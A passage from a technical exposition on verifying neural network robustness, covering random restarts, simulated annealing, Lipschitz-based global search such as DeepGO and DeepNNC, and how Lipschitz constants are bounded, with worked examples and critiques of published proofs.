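A defender can also train against the attack. Bubeck and colleagues recall that training on one-step attacks made networks fairly resistant to one-step attacks but not to multi-step ones, and that training on multi-step attacks gave better protection. They say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. The theorems are of limited use to a tester. They prove that certain networks are unsafe, but they do not give the lowest margin, and they give no reason to think that a trained network is safe when a gradient step fails on it.

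### Random restarts

The usual remedy for stopping in the wrong valley is to run the attack from many random starting points and keep the lowest margin. In the example, a downhill search with small enough steps reaches the counterexample from any start above 0.65. A uniformly random start lies there with probability 0.35, so seven restarts all miss with probability 0.65^7, or about 5%. The general rule is that n restarts miss with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one restart succeeds. To bring this down to β, the tester needs

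n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

The tester doesn't know p, just as a tester who samples at random doesn't know what fraction of X the counterexamples fill.

Agreement between restarts does not guarantee that they have found the worst input. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that the inventors of PGD saw many random starts lead to similarly high losses, which suggested to them that PGD reliably comes close to the worst input any gradient-based attack could find. This is evidence that the result does not depend heavily on the starting point. But when seven restarts miss the counterexample in the example, all seven end near x = 0.2 with a margin of about 0.2, so they agree almost perfectly even though the network is unsafe.

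Restarted descent has an advantage over plain random sampling because it only has to start in the right valley. In the example, the valley covers 35% of the interval, while the counterexamples cover 6.7%. In one dimension, this advantage may not justify the extra computation for the descent steps, since 44 random queries already find a counterexample with 95% probability. But in a ten-dimensional problem where the valley and the counterexamples took up the same fractions of each dimension, restarts would need about 109,000 runs for 95% confidence, while random sampling would need 1.7 trillion queries. Descent greatly reduces the computation here, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

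### Solis and Wets's condition

Restarts also provide something that a single PGD run lacks, which is a guarantee of reaching f* in the limit. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, prove this for any random search that meets two conditions. The search must never replace its best input with a worse one, and it must not be able to miss any region of positive volume forever. If p_k(A) is the probability that draw k lands in a region A, the second condition is that

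(1 − p_1(A)) × (1 − p_2(A)) × (1 − p_3(A)) × … = 0

for every A in X with positive volume. Uniform sampling satisfies it, since p_k(A) is then the same positive number every time.

To prove this, assume that the draws are independent, and let A be the set of inputs whose margin is at most f* + ε. The probability that the first k draws all miss A is the product of the first k factors, which tends to zero as k grows, so the probability that every draw misses A is zero. Once a draw hits A, the lowest margin u_k stays at or below f* + ε, because the search keeps its best input. The search therefore gets within ε of f* with probability one. This holds for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero, so with probability one the search gets within all these tolerances, and u_k → f*.

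The proof requires A to have positive volume. It does if the margin is continuous and X is a box or a ball. Solis and Wets give an example where this condition fails: a function equal to x² everywhere except at x = 1, where it is −10. Random draws almost surely never hit that point.

PGD with uniform restarts meets both conditions if the tester records the margin at every starting point and keeps the lowest margin seen. It is therefore asymptotically complete. The proof uses only the starting points, so the guarantee would hold even without the gradient steps. Neither PGD from a fixed start nor a search that draws all its starting points from one part of X has this guarantee.

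*On the Convergence of Statistical Search* (Devroye, 1976) shows that a search can converge to the minimum with few random draws. Trial k is drawn from a fixed distribution covering X with probability at least α_k. Otherwise, any procedure may choose the trial, including a person. The search converges with probability one if the sum of the α_k is infinite. This holds for α_k = 1/k, which may require only about 14 random draws on average in the first million trials. The theorem does not apply to α_k = 1/k², because the sum is finite and the search may make fewer than two random draws on average in an infinite run.

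The fraction of X that a target fills determines how many uniform samples it takes to hit it. A target half as wide as X in every dimension would be very large for a set of counterexamples. In 10 dimensions it fills 1/1,024 of X, and hitting it with 95% probability takes about 3,070 samples. In 20 dimensions it takes about 3.1 million. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the target fills about 10^−236 of X, and hitting it takes about 3 × 10^236 samples.

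In their own tests, Solis and Wets saw a much weaker dependence on dimension. On a function with a single valley, one of their local methods needed about 40 evaluations per dimension to reach the bottom. Descending a valley can thus take relatively few evaluations in high dimensions, even when finding the right valley takes many. Their version of random restarts, which ran a local search from each uniform draw, found the global minimum with the least work on average.

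They were pessimistic about stopping rules. The formula for n above would give one, but it needs a positive lower bound on p, which they say testers who need random search seldom have. They also report Dixon's observation that, however many points have been sampled, even a smooth function can have its global minimum in a region not yet sampled.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing tries to escape local minima without restarting. At each step it picks a random neighbour of the current input. It always moves there if the margin is lower, and moves with probability exp(−Δ/T) if the margin is higher by Δ. The temperature T starts high and falls towards zero, so the search moves freely at first and later settles.

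The way the temperature falls decides whether the search converges. Hajek (1985), in *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing*, states the exact condition for a finite set of inputs, such as a grid, on which the search can get from any input to any other. Define the depth of a local minimum as the least amount by which the margin must rise on the way to a lower input, and let d* be the greatest depth among local minima that are not global. If reaching one input from another requires climbing just as high in either direction, the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to one exactly when

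exp(−d*/T_1) + exp(−d*/T_2) + exp(−d*/T_3) + … = ∞

*Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the condition on the sum. At temperature T, an attempt to leave the deepest local minimum that is not global succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d*/T), where d* is the depth of that minimum. If these probabilities add up to infinity over all attempts, infinitely many attempts succeed, so the search cannot stay trapped.

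With the schedule T_k = c/ln(k + 1), each term equals (k + 1)^(−d*/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d*. Hajek published this theorem in full in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988).

Cooling this slow is rarely practical. On a fine grid over the one-dimensional example, the only non-global local minimum is at x = 0.2. To leave it, the search must climb from a value of 0.2 to 0.65, so d* is 0.45. The local and global minima differ in value by 0.3, so a search held at T = 0.05 would visit the local minimum about exp(−6), or 0.25%, as often as the global one. With c = 0.45, cooling to that temperature takes about 8,100 steps. If the minima differed by only 0.01 and d* were unchanged, the same ratio would require a temperature of about 0.0017, which would take about 10^117 steps to reach.

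The tester also doesn't know d*. The difference between the highest and lowest margin on X is always large enough to use as c, but the number of steps needed to reach a given temperature grows exponentially with c. In the example, the difference is 0.75, so cooling to a temperature of 0.05 would take about 3.3 million steps.

Faster cooling removes the guarantee. Suppose the temperature starts at 0.45 and halves every 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, an attempt to leave the wrong valley succeeds with probability of about exp(−1,024), or 10^−445. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite, and because Hajek's condition is necessary and sufficient, the probability of being at the global minimum does not tend to one. The same is true of every schedule that multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor below one at regular intervals.

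The theorem is stricter than a tester needs because it concerns the search's current input, while a tester can keep the best input visited so far. On a finite grid, annealing at a constant temperature eventually visits every input with probability one, so the best input found converges to a global optimum without cooling. This guarantee also holds only in the limit, and a tester can conclude no more from it than from random restarts.

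Neither random restarts nor simulated annealing is always faster. Hajek describes a problem made of N independent parts, each with a good and a bad local minimum. In each part, a restart reaches the good minimum half the time, so a single restart gets all N parts right with probability 2^−N, or about 10^−30 for N = 100. Restarts need exponentially many runs even to get clearly more than half of the parts right. Hajek finds annealing at a well-chosen constant temperature considerably faster on this problem. But he also cites a result by Sasaki on matching the vertices of a graph in pairs, a problem that other algorithms solve quickly. On one family of graphs, annealing at a constant temperature takes exponentially long on average.

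### Why local information is not enough

PGD, restarts and annealing use only the margins, and sometimes the gradients, at the inputs they visit, so the limits that Baritompa and Stephens proved for search without global information apply to them. For continuous margins, a deterministic search of this kind must sample densely. Suppose that it runs forever on some margin and never enters a small ball inside X. Adding a smooth hole within that ball, deeper than the current minimum, changes the margin only there. The search receives the same values and gradients as before, so it makes the same queries and misses the new minimum.

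A dense search comes arbitrarily close to every input, so it keeps querying near poor candidates and its queries cannot converge only to the worst-case inputs.

A similar argument applies to random search. If the search makes at most k queries and X is divided into M separate cells, the expected number of cells it enters is at most k, so there is at least one cell that it enters with probability at most k/M. If the hole is in that cell, the search behaves exactly as it would without the hole until it enters the cell, so it finds the new minimum with probability at most k/M. For 1,000 queries and a million cells, this bound is 0.1%, and using more cells makes it as small as one likes.

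This is compatible with the theorem of Solis and Wets, which fixes the function first and then lets the search run forever, so that uniform samples become dense. Here the budget is fixed first, and the function is then chosen so that the search fails within that budget. A search whose random draws do not become dense, such as annealing with fast cooling, can fail with high probability even if it runs forever.

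This argument applies to PGD even with white-box access. The weights determine the margin on all of X, but PGD uses them only to compute values and gradients at single inputs. To rule out narrow, deep holes, a tester needs some fact about the whole of X, such as a Lipschitz constant. The argument does not show that trained networks have such holes.

### Sampling with Lipschitz caps

Given a Lipschitz constant, even plain random sampling has a finite-time guarantee. In the one-dimensional example, at least 5% of the interval lies within 0.05 of the worst input, wherever that input is. After 59 uniform random queries, at least one is that close with 95% probability. With K = 3, the margin at that query is at most 0.15 above f*, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that f* is at least u − 0.15, where u is the lowest margin found. Ten evenly spaced queries, at the centres of ten equal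 intervals, give the same bound with certainty, so random sampling is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, combine it with gradient descent and local Lipschitz constants. Their method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability, is for neural ODEs, networks that compute how fast a state changes, so that running one means solving a differential equation. The starting state may be anywhere in a ball of radius δ_0. For each of a series of times, the method looks for the greatest distance that the state can have reached from the path that starts at the centre. This is a global minimisation with the distance's sign reversed. The worst starting state lies on the surface of the ball, so the method searches only there:

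1. Draw a point uniformly at random from the surface.
2. If it lies inside an existing cap, a round patch that an earlier search has already dealt with, draw again.
3. Otherwise, run gradient descent from the point to a local minimum.
4. Place caps around the starting point and the local minimum. A Lipschitz constant valid within each cap determines how large it can be.

The method computes these constants with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed limits on a formula's value over a whole region. It then produces an ellipsoid that contains every reachable state, up to a tolerance μ, with confidence 1 − γ. If many testers repeated the analysis with fresh random draws, at most a fraction γ of them would be expected to get a false bound. γ is not the fraction of starting states that may escape the ellipsoid.

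Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that the number of iterations is at most of the order of

ln(1/γ) × (δ_0/r)^{2n}

where n is the dimension of the state and r is a bound on the size of the caps. This is a known rate at a chosen confidence, which neither restarts nor annealing can offer. They expect the method to scale to large neural ODEs because it uses interval arithmetic only inside the caps, so its errors do not build up over time as they do in many deterministic methods. The bound on the iterations is less encouraging. If δ_0 is ten times r, the second factor is 10,000 for a state with two dimensions and 10^20 for one with ten.

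## Search with a known Lipschitz constant

With a Lipschitz constant K, a single query limits the margin on the whole of X. If the margin at an input y is f(y), then at every other input x

f(x) ≥ f(y) − K|x − y|

When the search varies one quantity, the graph of the right-hand side is an upside-down V with its tip at the queried point, and the margin cannot go below it. After k queries y_1, …, y_k, the margin lies on or above all k of these Vs, so it lies on or above the highest of them at each x:

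H_k(x) = max over j of [f(y_j) − K|x − y_j|]

The graph of H_k has a sawtooth shape. The minimum of H_k, l_k, is a certified lower bound on f*. The upper bound, u_k, is the lowest margin found so far.

The Piyavskii–Shubert method makes its next query where H_k is lowest, because that is where the margin could still be lowest. Bachoc and colleagues trace the method to two papers of 1972, one by Piyavskii and one by Shubert. In one dimension each step takes only arithmetic. Between two neighbouring queries a and b, the two Vs cross at

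x = (a + b)/2 − (f(b) − f(a))/(2K)

and their height there is

z = (f(a) + f(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

The search computes z for every pair of neighbours and queries the crossing point with the lowest z. On the one-dimensional example, with K = 3 and a first query at x = 0, it runs as follows:

| Query | x | Margin | Upper bound | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | −2.600 | 3.000 |
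| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −1.200 | 1.400 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.200 | −0.333 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.133 | 0.133 | −0.333 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.133 | −0.100 | 0.233 |
| 6 | 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |

Six queries prove that the minimum is −0.1. The box-splitting method of Entesari and colleagues still had a gap of 0.009 after 17.

Each query splits an interval in two, and both halves get the same new bound, midway between the old bound and the margin just found. The third query returned a margin of 0.533 where the bound was −1.2, so both halves got a bound of −0.333. The fourth query left the overall lower bound unchanged because it split only one of these halves, and the other still had a bound of −0.333. After the fifth query, the crossing points at 0.744 and 0.9 were also tied. Choosing 0.744 would have taken one more query.

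In the safe version of the example, with every margin raised by 0.3, the search proves safety after five queries, when the lower bound reaches 0.2.

The gap closed completely because K exactly equalled the slope of the steep valley. With K = 4, which is valid but a third larger than that slope, the search took 11 queries to bring the gap below 0.01.

### Why the search ends

The proof that the search reaches any tolerance ε in finite time takes a few lines. Suppose that after k queries the gap u_k − l_k is still greater than ε. The next query, y_{k+1}, is the point where H_k takes its lowest value, l_k. Since H_k is at least as high as each of its Vs, for every earlier query y_j

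l_k ≥ f(y_j) − K|y_{k+1} − y_j| ≥ u_k − K|y_{k+1} − y_j|

The second step holds because no queried margin is below u_k. Rearranging gives

|y_{k+1} − y_j| ≥ (u_k − l_k)/K > ε/K

So as long as the gap exceeds ε, each new query is more than ε/K away from all earlier ones. An interval of length 1 can hold only a limited number of such points, so the gap must fall to ε within K/ε queries, rounded up. For K = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is at most 300 queries, and the example needed six.

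The argument never uses the fact that K is valid, which is why a search with too small a K still finishes normally.

The convergence proof by Ruan and colleagues, who brought this search to neural networks, has two gaps. They show that the lower bounds keep rising and never exceed f*, and conclude that the bounds converge to f*. This doesn't follow, because a rising sequence can converge to a value below f*, just as 1 − 1/k stays below 2 but converges to 1. (The lower bounds also need not rise at every step, as the fourth query in the example shows.) For the upper bounds, the proof assumes that the queries eventually fill the whole interval. In general they do not, because the search never returns to an interval whose bound is already above f*. The theorem is still true in one dimension, since the separation argument proves it without either step.

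### Several inputs

With d inputs, the Vs become cones and the same separation argument applies. If the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate, the unit cube can contain at most (1 + K/ε)^d points that are all more than ε/K apart. The search is therefore complete in any dimension, given a valid K and exact arithmetic.

Finding the next query is much harder in higher dimensions than in one, where the lowest point of H_k is one of a short list of crossing points. In d dimensions, finding that point is itself a global minimisation problem, which Bachoc and colleagues compare to computing a Voronoi diagram, the division of a space into the regions nearest to each of a set of points. They report that the running time after n queries is believed to grow as n to a power proportional to d, not counting the time spent running the network.

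They analyse certified DOO, an alternative that needs less computation and is similar to the box-splitting method of Entesari and colleagues. On a cube, each split produces 2^d smaller cubes. Choosing the next cube to split takes little computation, so the running time after n queries is only of order n log n. However, the query positions are fixed, so the method cannot place queries where the cones cross.

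### The least number of queries that can suffice

A cleverer choice of queries cannot avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Suppose that a tester knows K, searches the unit cube, and gets a margin of 0.5 from every query. The margin may be 0.5 everywhere. It may also be

g(x) = 0.5 − K × (distance from x to the nearest query)

The function g has the same value at every queried point and satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the same K. Its minimum is 0.5 − Kρ, where ρ is the covering radius. To certify 0.5 as the minimum to within ε, the tester must rule out g, which requires ρ to be at most ε/K.

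Every input must then lie within ε/K of a query. The inputs that close to one given query fill a cube with sides of 2ε/K and a volume of (2ε/K)^d. The unit cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least

(K/(2ε))^d

queries. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers does not help, because the answers are all the same.

For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the base is 50:

| Input dimension | Queries needed in the worst case |
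|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 6.25 million |
| 8 | about 4 × 10^13 |
| 784 | about 10^1332 |

At a million queries per second, searching over four inputs takes about six seconds and searching over eight takes about 15 months. The last row is for a search that varies every pixel of an MNIST image.

A grid with 50 points along each side meets this limit exactly, so no method that uses only queries and K can do better in the worst case. Accepting a small risk of error hardly helps, because a randomised search would still have to visit about 95% of the 50^d cells for a 95% chance of finding a dip hidden in any one of them.

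The limit depends on how much the margin can vary across X as well as on the dimension. If every pixel may move by at most δ, X is a cube with sides of 2δ, and the count becomes (Kδ/ε)^d. When Kδ is at most ε, one query at the centre is enough in any dimension. One query is also enough to prove an image safe if its margin is greater than Kδ. This condition is hard to meet with many pixels, because K must allow for all of them moving at once in the most harmful directions. If each of 784 pixels can change the margin at a rate of 0.1, K may be as large as 78.4.

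### Why some margins cost less

The worst case is a flat margin, on which the search can never skip a region. Where the margin is well above f*, one query can rule out a wide neighbourhood. A query that returns f(x) rules out any margin below f* − ε within a distance of (f(x) − f* + ε)/K. The volume of that neighbourhood is proportional to the distance to the power d, so a rough count of the queries needed comes from adding up, over all of X, one divided by that volume. Bachoc and colleagues prove that this count is right up to constant and logarithmic factors. Written for minimisation, the number of queries needed to certify the minimum to within ε is nearly proportional to

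∫ dx / (f(x) − f* + ε)^d

with the integral taken over X. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu had proved the upper half of this result for one dimension in 1991 and described the extension to several as apparently difficult.

With tolerance ε = 0.01, the integral is about 4.0 for the one-dimensional example and 100 for a constant margin. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises these values to about 5.5 and 1,000. The example takes little computation because the margin rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so few inputs have margins close to f*.

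The margin's shape near its lowest point matters even more with several inputs. If the margin rises from a single lowest point in proportion to distance, the integral grows only as log(1/ε). If the bottom is rounded like a parabola, the integral grows as (1/ε)^(d/2), and if the margin is flat, it grows as (1/ε)^d. With four inputs, a tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the integral by about 100 for a rounded bottom and by 10,000 for a flat margin.

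The constants in the theorem grow exponentially with d, so it describes how the amount of search needed varies between margins in a fixed dimension, but does not make a search over 784 inputs practical. The tester also cannot compute the integral in advance without knowing f.

The theorem's lower bound holds even for an algorithm that knows the margin function exactly. Such an algorithm could query the worst input immediately, but its certificate would have to be valid for every function with the same K and the same values at the queried inputs, so it would still have to query the rest of X.

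An exception can occur when K is exactly the best Lipschitz constant, but only in two or more dimensions. Take a ball of radius 1 on which the margin is −K times the distance from the centre. A first query at the centre gives a lower bound equal to the margin itself, and a second at the surface closes the gap. The search therefore needs only two queries, whereas the integral predicts a number of order (1/ε)^(d−1). A tester will rarely know the best constant of an otherwise unknown function.

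### DeepGO

In neural network verification, this line of work begins with DeepGO, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2018. It computes the minimum and maximum of any Lipschitz continuous function of a network's outputs over a box of inputs. If the function is the margin, its minimum determines whether the network is safe over that box. If the function is the confidence in one class, meaning the probability the network assigns to it, the difference between the maximum and minimum measures how much that confidence can vary over the box. Because the search only queries the network, it can handle sigmoid, softmax and max-pooling layers, while many tools of the time accepted only ReLUs.

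DeepGO avoids the hard step of finding the lowest point among many cones by nesting one-dimensional searches. With two inputs,

min f(x_1, x_2) = min over x_1 of [min over x_2 of f(x_1, x_2)]

For each value of x_1 it tries, the outer search runs a complete inner search over x_2. The inner minimum is a Lipschitz function of x_1 with the same constant K, so the outer search can use the one-dimensional method unchanged. Each additional input adds another level of nested search.

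An inner search finds its minimum only to within its tolerance, so the outer search's sawtooth lower bound may be too high by that amount. Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add up across levels, so a tolerance of ε at each of d levels gives a total error of at most dε.

Each added input multiplies the number of queries. If every one-dimensional search takes six evaluations, as in the example, two inputs take 36 queries and eight take about 1.7 million. To keep the total error at ε, each level also needs the tighter tolerance ε/d, which raises the guaranteed upper bound to (dK/ε)^d queries. With eight inputs, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.7 × 10^23, far more than the 4 × 10^13 of a plain grid. In practice the search stops much earlier on most margins. Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that keeps all the one-dimensional searches open and always continues the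 most promising one, so it doesn't have to finish an inner search at a poor value of x_1.

They claim that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs varied, whereas the difficulty for methods that encode the network as constraints grows with the number of hidden units. Their argument for NP-hardness uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three alternatives. They construct a network with one input per variable, positive for true and negative for false, and one output per clause, which is negative if the assignment satisfies the clause and zero otherwise. The largest output can then be negative only if the formula has a solution.

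The paper instead states the equivalence as the claim that the largest output cannot be zero when the formula has a solution. This is false, because setting every input to zero makes every output zero, but the construction works if the question is whether the largest output can be negative. The paper only sketches the other half of the proof, that the problem lies in NP. The sketched algorithm guesses which inputs to vary and in what order, but the analysis adds the running times of the nested searches when it should multiply them. For deciding whether some margin lies below a threshold, up to a tolerance, a simpler argument is to guess the input itself to enough decimal places and run the network on it once.

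### How DeepGO performed

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK on six small networks, each with two inputs and one output. SHERLOCK is a program that alternates gradient descent with mixed-integer programming. The task was to find the output range to within 0.01.

| Hidden layers | Units | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
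| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO's reported average speed-up over SHERLOCK is 36 times, but this comes almost entirely from the last two networks. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 5 times faster. The SHERLOCK and Reluplex times come from the SHERLOCK paper, which used a 23-core workstation. DeepGO ran on a laptop, on networks its developers had trained on the same data, so the comparison is a rough guide. The times support the main claim, that the computation this search needs does not depend directly on the number of units, but two inputs are close to the best possible case for the search.

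A second set of tests used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues chose 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, and let the eight pixels in a group take any values from black to white. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in the right answer was 99.95%. DeepGO calculated that changing one group could only move this confidence between 74.36% and 99.98%, so the network would still have answered zero. On an image of a nine, the same kind of change could cut another network's confidence in the right answer to 1.8% and make it answer eight, while a third network's confidence stayed above 94.2%. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and group.

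These results are much stronger than those of a gradient attack because they cover every combination of values for the eight pixels. The other 188 pixels stay fixed, so the guarantee does not cover counterexamples that change any of them. The tolerance was 0.05. If that applied to each one-dimensional search, the seven inner levels could add an error of up to 0.35. A computed minimum of 74.36% could then correspond to a true minimum of about 39%, which is too low to rule out a different answer. The bounds also depend on K, which DeepGO can estimate from its own queries when it has no proven value.

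### Counting changed pixels

The eight-pixel tests do not show whether a different group of pixels would have been worse. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) search all groups of a given size. Their program, L0-TRE, measures the distance between two images by the number of pixels that differ (the Hamming distance), regardless of how much each pixel changes. It aims to find the largest number of pixels that can change in any way without altering the network's answer.

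The program first tries a grid of values for each single pixel and records the largest drop in the network's confidence in the correct class. If no single change alters the classification, the lower bound rises to one and the program goes on to pairs, then to triples. To get an upper bound, it combines the most damaging changes it has found until the network misclassifies the image. The result is exact when the two bounds are equal.

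The program runs the grid points in large batches on a graphics processor, but there are soon too many to run. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, about 307,000 pairs and about 80 million triples. With ten values per pixel, the triples alone take about 80 billion queries for one image. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard and acknowledges that convergence in finite time may be impractical for large networks.

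For the lower bound, a grid finds the minimum only to within K times its covering radius, so the result is exact only if the remaining margin exceeds that amount. The program also tests only the input at which confidence in the correct class falls furthest. With more than two classes, an input with a smaller fall can be the one that changes the predicted class, if a single other class gains all the confidence that the correct class loses. Minimising the margin instead of the confidence would remove this problem.

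### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one piece at a time and feeds part of its output back into itself. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) extend the nested search to such networks with a program called DeepAgn. For a fixed sequence length, they unroll the loop into an ordinary layered network, adding units that pass values through unchanged where a connection skips a layer. The unrolled network is Lipschitz continuous if its activation functions are. DeepAgn itself needs only the network's confidence values, so it is a black-box method. It finds the largest safe change by running the search repeatedly and halving the range of possible radii each time.

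DeepAgn is compared with POPQORN, which uses the weights to enclose the nonlinear parts of a recurrent network between planes. For an LSTM (a widely used recurrent design) that read an MNIST image in four pieces, DeepAgn gave an average safe radius of 0.3195 in about 250 seconds, and POPQORN gave 0.0004 in about 310 seconds. For a simple recurrent network of the same size, DeepAgn gave 0.1336 in 254 seconds, and POPQORN gave 0.0328 in 1.3 seconds.

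DeepAgn's radii presumably apply to changes in only a few pixels, because the query limit prevents a search of this kind from covering all 784 in a few minutes. Its larger radii therefore suggest tighter bounds than POPQORN's only if POPQORN had the same restriction.

Zhang and colleagues measured the running time and found that it rises exponentially with the number of changed pixels. Of the values of K they tried, those of 1 or more gave the correct radius, with larger values taking more iterations, while K = 0.1 gave an incorrect radius. Their convergence proof, like DeepGO's, argues from lower bounds that are rising and bounded, so it needs the same repair.

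The searched set can be very narrow. In one case study, the network sorts one-second recordings of 8,000 values each into 35 categories, and the search varies only seven of those values. The paper gives 0.1591 as the exact largest safe change, but also describes the network as safe at 0.2. These claims contradict each other if they refer to the same recording and the same seven values.

### Control loops

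Lipschitz search suits control systems better, because there can be few inputs even when the system is complicated. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) considers a network that controls a machine. The network reads the machine's state and sets the controls at regular intervals, and in between the machine follows a differential equation. The search varies the starting state to minimise or maximise one state variable at a chosen time, and each query is a simulation up to that time. Their program, DeepNNC, runs these searches separately and checks whether the resulting range overlaps a forbidden region.

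Many other tools enclose the possible states in a simple shape after each control step and pass that shape to the next step. Errors build up because every shape includes states that the system cannot reach. DeepNNC always goes back to the starting states, so it has no such shapes to pass on.

The difficulty moves into K. Let L_x and L_u be the Lipschitz constants of the machine's equation in the state and in the controls, and L_n that of the network. Over one control step of length δ, two nearby states can move apart by a factor of at most

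(1 + L_u L_n δ) × exp(L_x δ)

and the factors multiply from step to step. With all three constants equal to 1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.22 per step and about 17,000 after 50 steps. This proves that a K exists for any finite time, but a search with so large a K would rule out very little with each query. DeepNNC estimates K from its queries instead. Zhang and colleagues call the result sound whenever the search stops, which is true only if the estimate is high enough.

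On six benchmarks with up to four types of controller each, DeepNNC took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds. The paper reports that it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. Its reachable sets were also smaller than those of the tools it was compared with for accuracy, by about 4% to 77% in the case of Verisig 2.0. DeepNNC's sets were still 1.8 to 26 times as large as the area spanned by 1,000 simulated runs. Some of the extra area may be reachable, because 1,000 runs can miss extreme states.

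The largest case is an aircraft with 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between 0.9 and 1. DeepNNC's ranges for the following two seconds lay outside the required region, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the controller is unsafe. One simulated flight outside the region would also prove this, so the global guarantee would have been needed only if the controller had passed.

For systems with more inputs, they suggest running the one-dimensional search along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through every part of the box. This search still uses only queries and K, so the limit of (K/(2ε))^d still applies. Entesari and colleagues compute bounds on the Lipschitz constant by convex optimisation before the search begins, so their results for control loops do not depend on an estimate. They also use sample trajectories to choose the directions in which to measure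 the reachable set, so they can enclose it in a tilted shape that fits more closely than an upright box.

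## Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A Lipschitz search can prove a network safe only if the K it uses is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant, because a smaller K may give a false lower bound. A counterexample found by the search is valid whatever K was used.

On a box or a ball, the smallest valid K is the margin's steepest slope anywhere in X. Finding this slope exactly is a global optimisation problem, like the one the search needs K to solve. But any larger K is also valid, so the tester needs only an upper bound on it.

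### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds constants and applies a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU. The matrix can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs by at most its norm ‖W‖, and a ReLU never increases a distance. For a network with m layers, it follows that

K ≤ ‖W_m‖ × … × ‖W_2‖ × ‖W_1‖

This bound is easy to compute but usually far too high. Take a ramp built from two ReLUs:

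r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Multiplying the norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices gives an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the bound can be loose. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its smallest Lipschitz constant K is 1. The first layer's weights are (1, 1) and the second layer's are (1, −1). Both have norm √2, so the bound is 2. The first layer passes any change in x equally to both units, while the second responds most strongly when the units change in opposite directions, so no change in x can produce the worst case in both layers at once.

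The six-ReLU network of the one-dimensional example has layer norms of 2, 4.50 and 1.41. Their product is 12.7, which is 4.2 times the smallest valid K of 3. Overestimating K by this factor multiplies the worst-case number of queries by 4.2 in one dimension and by about 100,000 in eight.

The error grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculate that in an idealised network with unrelated layers, the product is too high by a factor of about π for every layer of nonlinear units, or about 100 for five weight layers. They also trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search gives a good approximation of the true constant. The product was 33 with four layers, compared with 6.6 from the grid search, and 19,248 with ten layers, compared with 17.1.

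For AlexNet, an early image classifier, they obtained a product of 36 million. The margin is a difference between two scores, so its K can be up to √2 times the K for the whole list of scores. With this bound, an image with a margin of 10 would be provably safe only within a Euclidean distance of 2 × 10^−7. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image about 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

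Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, reduces the error by treating neighbouring layers in pairs. It lowers the ten-layer figure from 19,248 to 2,463. On larger networks it relies on a greedy search for a maximum, and if the search misses the maximum, the result may be too small to be a valid K. The plain product has a similar but smaller risk, because the usual way to compute the norm of a large matrix approaches it from below.

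A derivation can also contain an error. Ruan and colleagues give a constant for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, but their formula uses the scores where it should use the probabilities. If two scores both stay between −0.01 and 0.01, the formula gives about 0.01, while the true slope of each probability with respect to its own score is about 0.25. A K built on this formula could therefore be 25 times too small.

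### The smallest constant is NP-hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the smallest K exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers of weights. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the slope depends on the combination. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and a hundred have about 10^30. They show that a fast method for finding the steepest combination would also solve a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

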